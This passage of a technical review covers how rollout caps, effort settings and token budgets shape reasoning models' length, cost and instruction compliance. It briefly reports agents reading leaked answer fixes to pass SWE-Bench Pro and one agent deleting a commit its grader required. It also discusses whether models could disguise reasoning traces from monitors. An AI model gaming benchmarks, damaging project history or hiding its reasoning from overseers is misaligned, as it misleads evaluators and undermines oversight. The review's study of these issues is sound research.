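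A similar method made responses more accurate but also longer. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong response, and they don't penalize the tokens before it. On mathematics, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 61.7 percent with GRPO to 65.7 percent, and its average response grew from 1,279 to 1,506 tokens. When they rewarded the part before the mistake as highly as a correct answer, the average reached 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0 percent. They suspect that the model had learned to lengthen the early, error-free part of its solutions.

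### Budget internalization

Zavidnyi and colleagues studied the effect of the rollout cap directly. They trained three small models with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems: Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They deliberately set the caps below the lengths that the models normally needed, then tested the trained models on 60 AIME problems with much higher limits. Each training run used three random seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3.5-4B, where 4k means 4,096 tokens:

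| Output limit in testing | Original model | Trained with 4k cap | Trained with 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 |

Training with a 4k cap raised the model's accuracy by 34.8 points at 4k but lowered it by 30.2 points at 64k. Testing only at the training cap would show the large gain and miss the loss. At the 64k limit, the trained model averaged 4,970 tokens, compared with 27,320 for the original model. The researchers call this budget internalization. Above the training cap, the original model keeps reasoning and improving, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off.

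All 18 runs showed the same reversal. The highest limit in the next table is 64k for Qwen and 16k for the other two models.

| Model | Rollout cap | Change at the cap (points) | Change at the highest limit (points) | Original length | Trained length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
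| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

Doubling the cap nearly doubled Gemma's and Nemotron's usual length after training, but increased Qwen's by only a quarter. The Qwen version trained with a 4k cap often ran past 4k when allowed to. The models seem to have shifted their whole range of lengths rather than learned to stop at a specific length, though Zavidnyi and colleagues note that their measurements can't show whether a model represents the cap.

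The effect also appeared when the researchers trained the models on 104 kinds of computer-generated reasoning puzzles instead of mathematics. On AIME, Qwen gained 31.1 points at a 4k-token limit but lost 25.0 at 64k, and Gemma showed the same pattern. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap and lost 10.6 at the highest limit. *LACONIC* reports a similar result for DeepScaleR, which fell from 38.8 to 29.6 percent on AIME 2024 after GRPO alone, even though the test allowed it 32,000 tokens.

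On other subjects, training with a cap often shortened responses considerably with little loss of accuracy. The Qwen model trained on mathematics with the 8k cap lost 2.2 points on GPQA's science questions at 64k and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench. Its average response fell from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. With the 4k cap, it lost about 9 points on each. Nemotron trained with the 2k cap scored 4.0 points higher than the original on GPQA but 4.2 lower on LiveCodeBench. These tests used one training run per condition, so the small differences are uncertain.

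### What the trained model learned

Some of the trained model's gain at low limits comes from finishing its responses. At 4k tokens, the original Qwen model never completed an AIME response, so Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing to make it answer from its unfinished reasoning, and compared this with ordinary generation at the same total limit. On AIME, budget forcing raised accuracy from 0.6 to 9.4 percent, far short of the trained model's 35.9 percent. On GPQA, it raised accuracy from 4.0 to 60.3 percent, close to the trained model's 67.2 percent. So the original model could usually have answered the GPQA science questions within the limit but hadn't stopped reasoning, while on AIME the training taught it to make more progress within the same limit.

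They then tried to undo the effect by using "Wait" up to four times to prolong the trained model's reasoning. At the 64k limit, this added about 2,600 tokens per response. Accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early.

The conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it. The extra tokens brought the average on AIME to roughly 7,500, while the original model made most of its gains between 8k and 32k. Adding "Wait" also often fails to help small models that have had no such training. A model that could still use 20,000 more tokens might well not show it in this test.

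### Why a cap teaches brevity

The cause lies partly in how training scores a response that hits the cap. Take a group of eight responses to one question, of which three are correct, one is wrong, and the cap cuts off the other four. The three correct ones get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives

score for a correct response = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

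score for every other response = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

The four unfinished responses get the same score as the wrong one, even if they were on the way to the right answer. Had they finished correctly, seven of the eight responses would have been right, and each of those seven would have scored +0.38. The cap therefore makes training strongly discourage long reasoning that it would otherwise have mildly encouraged.

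The 8k cap must often have cut off responses that would have been correct. On the DeepScaleR problems, the original Qwen model needed more than 8k tokens for 79 percent of its responses, and with a 64k limit it got 77 percent right. The 21 percent that finished within 8k can account for at most 21 points of that 77. So at least 56 percent of all responses, or about seven in ten of those longer than 8k, would have been cut off at 8k but correct with the 64k limit.

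Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see which mattered. All the runs in this table started from Qwen3.5-4B, and the figures are the change in AIME accuracy from that model, in points. The reinforcement learning runs had an 8k cap.

| Training | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
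| Ignore unfinished responses | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Force an answer from unfinished responses | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Dr. GRPO's length correction | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak tie to the original model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong tie to the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4k | +9.3 | −38.4 |

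Each row is a single run, and the 95 percent intervals on the underlying scores extend up to about 11 points either way, so only the large differences are informative.

Correcting GRPO's length bias made no real difference, so that bias was not the main cause here. Ignoring unfinished responses didn't help much either, even though it removed the direct push away from long reasoning. The only successes left to reinforce were short, and reinforcing those was apparently enough to shorten all responses. If anything, an extra penalty near the cap made the loss worse.

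With budget forcing, the model had to answer when it reached the cap, using up to 120 more tokens, so a long trace could still earn a reward. This nearly eliminated both the loss at 64k and the gain at 8k. The strong penalty for moving token probabilities too far from the original model's partly reduced both. No version kept the whole gain and avoided the loss, and both may come from the same pressure to finish in time.

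The last two rows show that the damage can occur without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses, using either traces that ended naturally within 4k tokens or longer traces that software cut at 4k before forcing a correct answer. Only the cut traces caused the damage. The researchers treat the two sets as differing only in how the reasoning ended, but the sets probably also differ in difficulty, since questions with short solutions tend to be easier. The model trained on uncut traces may have learned to be brief on easy questions, which would do no harm on AIME, while the model trained on cut traces may have learned to break off in the middle of hard ones. The mild effect on GSM8K fits either explanation, because the cap cut off only 24 percent of responses there.

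### A cap the model keeps and a budget it ignores

The same model that adapted to an unannounced cap responded only slightly to an explicit one. Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget" at the start of the original Qwen model's trace, with N set to 4k or 16k, and let it write up to 64k tokens. The average response fell from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 for both values of N. Moving the sentence to the user's message or the system prompt made little difference.

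Training under a 4k cap, by contrast, brought the average down to 4,970 tokens with no length instruction in the prompt, and responses stayed at roughly that length after the cap was removed. The difference makes sense because a stated budget works only if the model has learned to connect a number in its prompt with when to stop. The cap works without that connection because it determines which responses training reinforces over hundreds of steps, which changes the model's default behavior.

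Models that also saw the budget in the prompt during training wrote less when given the notice, but their accuracy fell. A model trained with a 4k cap and a matching notice averaged 5,600 tokens without the notice and 2,500 with it, and its AIME accuracy dropped from 52.2 to 38.3 percent. The paper doesn't make clear whether software also cut these responses off at the stated budget, which could explain part of the drop. For a model trained with a 16k cap and notice, the notice shortened responses from 10,600 tokens to 9,300 and lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 59.4 percent. Each model saw only one budget in training, so it had no chance to learn what a different number would mean. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several caps and telling the model which one applies, but they haven't yet tested whether that would keep the gains at low limits without the losses at high ones.

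## Thinking budgets and effort settings in deployed models

Most people who use reasoning models don't train or host them. They choose a setting, and the developer decides what it does. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes two such settings for Nemotron 3 Super. The reasoning budget is an enforced cap on thinking tokens. The low-effort flag instructs the model to reason more briefly, but NVIDIA calls it a "soft, advisory hint", and it sets no limit on the length of the trace.

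Even under the strict control, a trace can exceed its budget. NVIDIA's limiter can extend the budget, by 10 percent by default, so that the model can finish its sentence. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the trace could therefore reach 1,100.

The main developers' settings fall between these two or match one of them:

| Models | Setting | Kind | Does the model see it? | Can reasoning exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
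| Nemotron 3 Super | Reasoning budget | Cap | It doesn't need to | Slightly at most |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Low-effort flag | Hint | Yes | There is no number to exceed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Effort level | Hint | Yes | There is no number to exceed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum output tokens | Cap on reasoning and answer together | It doesn't need to | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Effort level | Hint | Unclear | There is no number to exceed |
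| Gemini 3 | Thinking level | Hint | Unclear | There is no number to exceed |
| Gemini 2.5 | Thinking budget | Soft cap | Unclear | Possibly |
| Qwen3 | Thinking budget | Cap | Only when it takes effect | No |

These settings let a user ask for less reasoning or cut it off, but none lets the user set an exact target, such as 2,000 tokens, as L1's exact version did.

### What each developer promises

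Anthropic is the most explicit about the limits of its effort setting, which its *Effort* describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, from low to max, and defaults to high. The level affects tool calls and explanations as well as thinking, although Anthropic says it barely changes the length of this model's replies. The only hard limit is the maximum number of output tokens, which covers both the reasoning and the answer. Anthropic advises setting a large maximum at high effort and above to leave room for the answer.

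Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the software writes Claude's effort level into the prompt, so the level is a text instruction to the model. It resembles the stated thinking budgets that s1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not follow, but it contains no number. At high effort, Claude almost always thinks before answering, while at low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks.

Anthropic used to offer a thinking budget in tokens. By May 2026, it had deprecated the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in favor of an effort setting. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reject any request that includes a thinking budget.

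OpenAI's models also take a named effort level. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent GPT-5.6 requests that specified no level, and the responses listed the level as medium, which matches OpenAI's documentation. Raschka notes that Ultra, a setting on GPT-5.6 Sol, uses about as much effort as Max but speeds up the work with four subagents.

Google has also moved from numbers to levels. For Gemini 2.5, users set a thinking budget in tokens, which Google Cloud describes both as an upper limit and as a "soft upper limit". It is safer to assume the limit is soft. For Gemini 3, Google introduced a thinking level, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presents as a simpler control over the maximum depth of thinking. A request that includes both a level and a budget returns an error. Users can't turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. On models with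 a minimal level, complex coding tasks may still trigger a little thinking at that level, according to Docs.rs' *ThinkingLevel*.

Qwen3 has a hard cap on thinking tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the exception among recent designs. The model gets no information about the limit until the software interrupts its reasoning, so it can't pace that reasoning to fit.

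Gateways can change effort levels as well as token budgets. For Gemini 3 models, the shared effort control in Vercel's gateway changes every level except low, including medium, to high. Docker describes a tool that passes thinking budgets to some providers but currently ignores them for xAI and Mistral.

### Why developers moved to levels

Google gave simplicity as its reason. Anthropic argues that letting the model decide when to think suits work that mixes trivial and difficult requests, or a long task whose steps need different amounts of reasoning. A fixed token budget works poorly here because the right budget for planning a program is far too large for confirming that a file exists.

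Two other reasons seem likely, though neither company gives them. A token number looks like a firm limit, but models tend to exceed it unless software enforces it. Agents also use much of their token budget outside the reasoning trace, on tool calls and rereading their own history, which a thinking budget doesn't cover. Anthropic has since returned to numbers with an advisory token budget for a whole task, which suits agents better.

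Effort levels are less precise than token budgets, and their meaning can change between models. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5. It also lowered the default for Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that doesn't set a level gets less effort after upgrading from Opus 5.

### How developers train the levels

Sun and colleagues point out that companies disclose their methods only in part, and that identically named settings can work quite differently. The published recipes include these:

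- OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, to follow effort keywords in the system prompt.
- DeepSeek trained separate specialists for DeepSeek-V4, with different length penalties and context windows, and distilled them into one model.
- Moonshot AI set the budget behind Kimi K3's overrun penalty separately for each problem. In agent tasks, the count includes the text of tool calls as well as the reasoning.
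- Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a continuous effort value during reinforcement learning and charged it for each token.

The Inkling approach is the easiest to reason about. In its simplest form, such a reward would be

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − price × tokens used

with a lower price at higher effort. At a price of 0.0001 per token, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.00001, a gain of one point is enough. A model that learned this perfectly would stop early at every level on problems it was sure of, and the levels would differ mainly on hard ones.

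A model trained with a length penalty may still fail at a higher effort level on problems it solves at a lower one. Training rewards the average result, so performance can drop on some problems as long as it improves on more.

### What higher effort buys

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Inkling and three sizes of GPT-5.6, at different effort levels on AIME 2026, GPQA and two sets of agent tasks. To separate waste from useful work, they compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every level.

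Costs on these tasks did not converge across effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, going from low to xhigh effort multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the software problems of SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The largest increase for any model on any benchmark was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model adjusts to difficulty. This suggests that the models have not fully learned to weigh each token's cost against its benefit.

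Part of the extra cost comes from longer runs rather than longer traces. Sol averaged 14.7 model calls per SWE-Bench Pro task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Each call reprocesses the run's history, and charges for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

Turning reasoning off can have the same effect. On tasks it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, which made no reasoning 4.6 times as expensive. Cuadron and colleagues found a related pattern in o1, which scored higher for overthinking at low effort.

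Higher effort usually raised the total number of tasks solved, but not at every step. Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. This is weak evidence that xhigh made Sol worse, because each agent task ran only once per level. When Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. Users may still see them, since they normally run a task only once.

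Some of the apparent gain from higher effort came from looking up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's history, including the change that fixed the problem. Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Accuracy can therefore rise with effort both because a model solves problems better and because it is more persistent in finding leaked answers.

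Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not it helped. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both the lowest and highest effort, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. In one task that GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, it checked its work more at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the grader required.

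For some tasks, reasoning makes no difference on average. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 77 models could reliably count identical items in a row, with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, though individual models gained or lost a lot. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Dai and Fan designed their counting task so that written notes don't help, so the result provides little evidence about mathematics or programming. Their method is more widely useful, because they included only pairs in which they could verify that reasoning was actually off when disabled. Without that check, a comparison may include models that reasoned despite the setting, which would hide some of reasoning's benefits and drawbacks.

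### Letting the model choose

If a model could tell in advance how much effort a task needs, the user wouldn't have to choose an effort level. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick the level from the task description alone, but their picks had no consistent advantage over random choice. Adaptive thinking is easier because the model can also adjust after it starts thinking, but it still has to decide whether to start.

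In Moon's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have decided to think too little on one AIME 2026 problem. Five requests with no effort level set all gave the same wrong answer and cost $0.000648 each, about 1 percent of the average for the whole set and too little to pay for much reasoning. With effort set to high, the model again gave cheap wrong answers, but it once reasoned at length and got the problem right, at a cost of $0.39. The case shows that leaving depth to the model can cause too little thinking as well as too much, but not how common such failures are, because Moon selected the problem after seeing the results.

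High effort is Sonnet 5's default, and Anthropic says that setting it explicitly gives exactly the same behavior as leaving it out. But in Moon's main comparison, with 150 calls for each version, the explicit setting cost 15 percent more on average ($0.0803 against $0.0700), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 139 and 137 correct.

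If Anthropic's description is right, the difference came from chance or from the conditions of the test, in which the explicit request always entered the queue first. The $0.39 answer alone accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Anyone comparing two real effort levels on 30 problems should therefore be cautious about a cost difference of this size.

A practical alternative is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues found that, compared with always using the highest level, this cut the median cost by 25 percent on AIME, 42 percent on GPQA and 16 percent on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it lowered the cost for four of the eight models and raised it for the other four.

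Success rates matched or exceeded those at the highest level every time, but the comparison nearly guarantees this because the policy gets a second attempt whenever the benchmark's own grader marks the first as a failure. A fairer test would also allow a second attempt when a run at the highest level fails. The method is still sensible where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, as with code that has good tests. It can't help much with a legal memo, where checking the memo may take as long as writing it.

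### Setting a budget in money

Users usually pay for thinking tokens at the same rate as answer tokens, so the length of the trace largely determines the bill. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of runs with reasoning enabled. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the share rose from 76.7 percent at high effort to 85.5 percent at xhigh, with only a small gain in accuracy.

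A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low bill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight models in pairs and counted how often the one with the lower listed price cost more to run. This happened in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8 percent) in the first version of the paper. The revised version has 336 comparisons. According to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, these drew on more than 6,800 tasks, and the model with the lower listed price cost more in 32 percent of comparisons.

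One AIME problem shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved it in much the same way and wrote answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Although Gemini's price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, its answer cost about 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues removed the cost of thinking from the first version's data, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

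The most extreme figures need some care because the models ran at different settings: GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking off. The largest gap, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower listed price, therefore mostly reflects the difference between thinking and not thinking. The gap on the same benchmark was still 6.2 times between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned. The study also did not account for whether the answers were correct when analyzing cost, so it can't show which model was the better value.

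The cost of the same request can also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each AIME problem. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded about 2. Thinking tokens make up most of the bill, so the cost would vary almost as much.

Only a hard cap guarantees that a request stays within a fixed budget. At GPT-5.2's price of $14 per million output tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens keeps the output cost below $0.90 at any effort level. Setting the cap near the usual cost would be a mistake, however. In Moon's test of Claude Sonnet 5 at its default level, the median call cost $0.04, but one call in twenty cost at least $0.24 and the most expensive cost $0.53. A cap at twice the median would have cut off many of the longer responses, and the user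 would have paid for reasoning but received no answer.

For an agent, a cap on each request isn't enough, because the number of requests isn't fixed. In one example from the Hindustan Times report, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed a task in 85 steps for $1, while the nominally cheaper Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed. The budget has to apply to the whole run, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

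Budgeting for large volumes is easier because random variation averages out, as a Google spokeswoman told the newspaper. When the same request is repeated, Chen and colleagues found a typical spread (standard deviation) of 29 percent of the average cost. If the runs are independent, the spread for a total of 100 requests would be about 3 percent. Costs vary much more across different requests. On several benchmarks, the spread across questions was more than twice the average for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The total for 100 varied requests could therefore still easily be off by 20 percent, and it would take about 10,000 requests to reduce that to 2 percent.

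A cost forecast based on last month's average holds only while the model, its default effort level and the mix of tasks stay the same. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on one set of benchmarks, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75 percent.

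Cost per correct answer, which includes the money spent on failed attempts, is the most useful figure for planning. In Moon's test at default settings, it was $0.025 for GPT-5.6 Terra, $0.077 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $0.216 for Claude Fable 5. With one attempt per problem, Fable solved all 30 problems and Terra solved 28. Whether two more correct answers justify paying almost nine times as much per correct answer depends on the consequences of a wrong one.

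## What length compliance shows about controllability

To stay within a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, a model has to take account of the limit, track how much it has written, choose an approach that fits, and stop at the limit even if more reasoning might help. Failure at any of these steps produces the same overrun, so an overrun alone doesn't show which step failed.

### What an overrun can reflect

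Sometimes the limit never reaches the model, as when a gateway apparently converted GPT-5.1's token ceilings into an effort level. An instruction can also reach the model but lose influence as the trace grows. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* tested this by repeating instructions about the response, such as its language or format, at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59.3 percent of prompts, up from 43.8, but its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. Many of its earlier failures therefore involved instructions it could follow when it had just read them.

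A model that tries to stay within a token budget may still exceed it because it counts poorly, though a running count can reduce this problem. Even with an accurate count, the model may not be able to solve the problem within the budget. An overrun on an AIME problem is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than one on GSM8K, where models can often answer with far fewer tokens than they use.

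A length limit conflicts directly with the task only when the model has to stop reasoning. Training can cause a model to miss that limit without anything like a refusal. The s1 model kept reasoning after its own countdown reached zero, but its training had not penalized overruns. Even L1's length reward favors some overruns, so a model that exceeds its target after such training may be doing what its training rewarded.

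Researchers would have to show that a model had registered the limit, had an accurate count, and could have stopped before calling an overrun defiance. They could test for this by giving the model the same limit and a running count on two sets of problems, one where extra reasoning helps and one where it doesn't. If the model overran only where extra reasoning helps, it would be trading off compliance against answer quality. The budget experiments on s1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't include this comparison. Even s1's longer steps, which looked like a way around the step limit, may have come from how the researchers cut the traces.

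Compliance is also ambiguous evidence of controllability. Models that have internalized a rollout cap stay near it even when the prompt sets no limit, so they would appear to follow any budget slightly above their usual length.

### Other instructions about the trace

Users can specify a reasoning trace's length, among other features, but models follow most of these instructions poorly. *ReasonIF* gave six open reasoning models 300 problems, each with one of six instructions: keep to a word limit, use a particular language, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON format, use only capital letters, or use no commas. The instruction applied either to the reasoning trace or, in a second condition, to reasoning the models wrote out in the main response. Average compliance was 15.6 percent in the trace and 57.3 percent in the response.

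Some of the 15.6 percent is luck. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would pass 27 percent of them, about the same as the lowest-scoring model. The word limits were set so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would already meet them. A model could therefore ignore every instruction and still score up to about 8 percent overall. A model can't produce a trace in capital letters or JSON by luck, and no model complied with either instruction.

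The word limits were also stricter for the other five models, because GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote the shortest traces. One round of feedback raised average compliance by about 17 points, with especially large gains on the word limit. But the second prompt included the model's first attempt, so the model often had less to work out.

Compliance was generally lower on harder problem sets. Similarly, token budgets seem to have more effect on easy problems. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78, although each model's correlation is based on only five problem sets.

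*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced a larger test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction to leave something out of the trace, add something to it, or change its style. In one example, the model has to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". A model's chain-of-thought controllability is the share of its traces that comply. The test has no category for length instructions.

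In the March 2026 version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.7 percent of traces and 61.9 percent of final answers. The abstract of the conference version gives 5 percent for traces.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which accompanied the March version, reports scores from 0.1 to 15.4 percent across 13 models. Larger models scored somewhat higher, with diminishing gains. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold as OLMo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it, so in those cases they had evidently processed the instruction and failed at a later stage.

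Longer traces may break instructions more often partly because each token is another chance to do so. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each token. It will complete 500 tokens without breaking the rule 61 percent of the time, but 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time, even though its control over each token is the same. This could explain many failures to avoid a word. It explains less about failures to follow a style, because these often occur at the start of the trace. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that more than 63 percent of traces with low compliance scores broke the instruction at the first token.

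A model can break a style instruction in its first sentence, but it exceeds a length limit only by continuing too long. It can therefore be poor at starting a reasoning trace in an unusual style and good at ending one on time, or the reverse.

### Reasoning and obedience in the final answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* instead measures whether reasoning models follow instructions about their responses. Each of the 420 prompts in its benchmark, MathIF, combines a math problem with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit on the answer. The best of the 23 open models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.7 percent of prompts. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models and found that explicit reasoning can make models considerably worse at following instructions.

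Longer traces went with lower compliance in MathIF. Difficulty could explain that, but forcing a small R1 model to continue with "Wait" also steadily lowered its compliance on GSM8K. The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning with different rollout caps:

| Rollout cap | Followed every instruction (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
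| 1k | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| 2k | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4k | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8k | 14.3 | 39.8 |

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* reports that compliance declines consistently as the cap rises. The table supports this only weakly, since the number of compliant responses differs by 20 out of 420 prompts between the 1k and 8k caps, and compliance was slightly higher at 4k than at 2k.

The benchmark also included both versions of L1, which was trained to meet length targets on mathematics and typically misses them by about 18 percent. Each version followed every instruction in 19.8 percent of prompts, compared with 14.5 percent for DeepScaleR, the model they came from. Learning to control length apparently didn't make L1 worse at following other instructions. Shorter traces could account for the gain, though, so it may not reflect a general improvement in following instructions.

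Training for reasoning doesn't inevitably cause this loss. Reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered full compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 16.0 to 10.5 percent, but only to 14.5 percent when the model also earned a small reward for using the markers around its reasoning.

### What changes compliance

A small amount of training can raise compliance in the trace. In work published in April by the evaluation organization METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each, made by editing the models' own traces to obey ReasonIF's six instructions. Average compliance on CoT-Control, which the training data didn't include, rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. Both tests include an instruction to use capital letters, and excluding it reduced the gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Because so few examples were enough, Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the models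 already had some of this ability and the training brought it out.

Length was an exception, since compliance with ReasonIF's word limit fell. The same happened at first when ReasonIF fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B. After 238 examples, overall compliance had risen from 11 to 27 percent, but compliance with the word limit had dropped. After another 715 examples, word-limit compliance reached 38 percent, above where it started, and overall compliance reached 44 percent. Accuracy on the problems fell from 77 to 68 percent over the full course of fine-tuning.

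Length is probably harder to teach through examples because the model has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need. Capitalization is easier because an editor can capitalize a trace without changing its reasoning, and the model can learn to do the same one token at a time. Another likely reason is that only 72 percent of the word-limit examples in ReasonIF's training data stayed within their limit, compared with at least 93 percent compliance for every other instruction.

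Van Deventer and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for failures of style and format. Without any instruction, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B gave the word "Okay" a probability of more than 99 percent at the start of the trace. Instructions that ruled out this opening raised the combined probability of compliant openings, but it stayed below 0.25 percent, so ordinary sampling almost never revealed the effect.

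Preventing the models from starting with their two usual words raised average compliance from 7.8 to 25.4 percent for Qwen and from 2.9 to 22.5 percent for OLMo. Also adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49.0 and 37.4 percent. Much of the apparent lack of control therefore came from a strong habit at the start of the trace.

None of their eight instructions concerned length, but the same measurement would be useful at the end of the trace. Researchers could compare the probability of the end-of-thinking delimiter near the limit with and without a budget in the prompt. If the budget raised the probability, but not enough to end many traces, the limit would be affecting the model too weakly. If the probability didn't change, the model would be failing either to process the limit or to track how many tokens it had used.

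The study also suggests that controllability may not be a single ability. Across 12 models, scores on the six tasks that involved adding text or changing style had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, and scores on the two tasks that involved leaving something out had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so models that did better on one group tended to do slightly worse on the other. Twelve models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to treat length control as a measure of other kinds of control.

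### Reassurance or loss of obedience

OpenAI regards low controllability as good news. Developers use other models to monitor reasoning traces for signs of misbehavior, and a model that can't change its trace when asked may also be unable to disguise it. OpenAI is cautious about this evidence, acknowledging that following instructions is only a proxy, that nobody knows why the scores are low, and that monitoring could fail for other reasons. It planned to report the measure as an early warning for new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

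Nishimura-Gasparian notes that controllability had already risen from 2.6 percent in GPT-5 to 6.0 percent in GPT-5.1 and 15.4 percent in GPT-5.2, apparently without a clear explanation from OpenAI.

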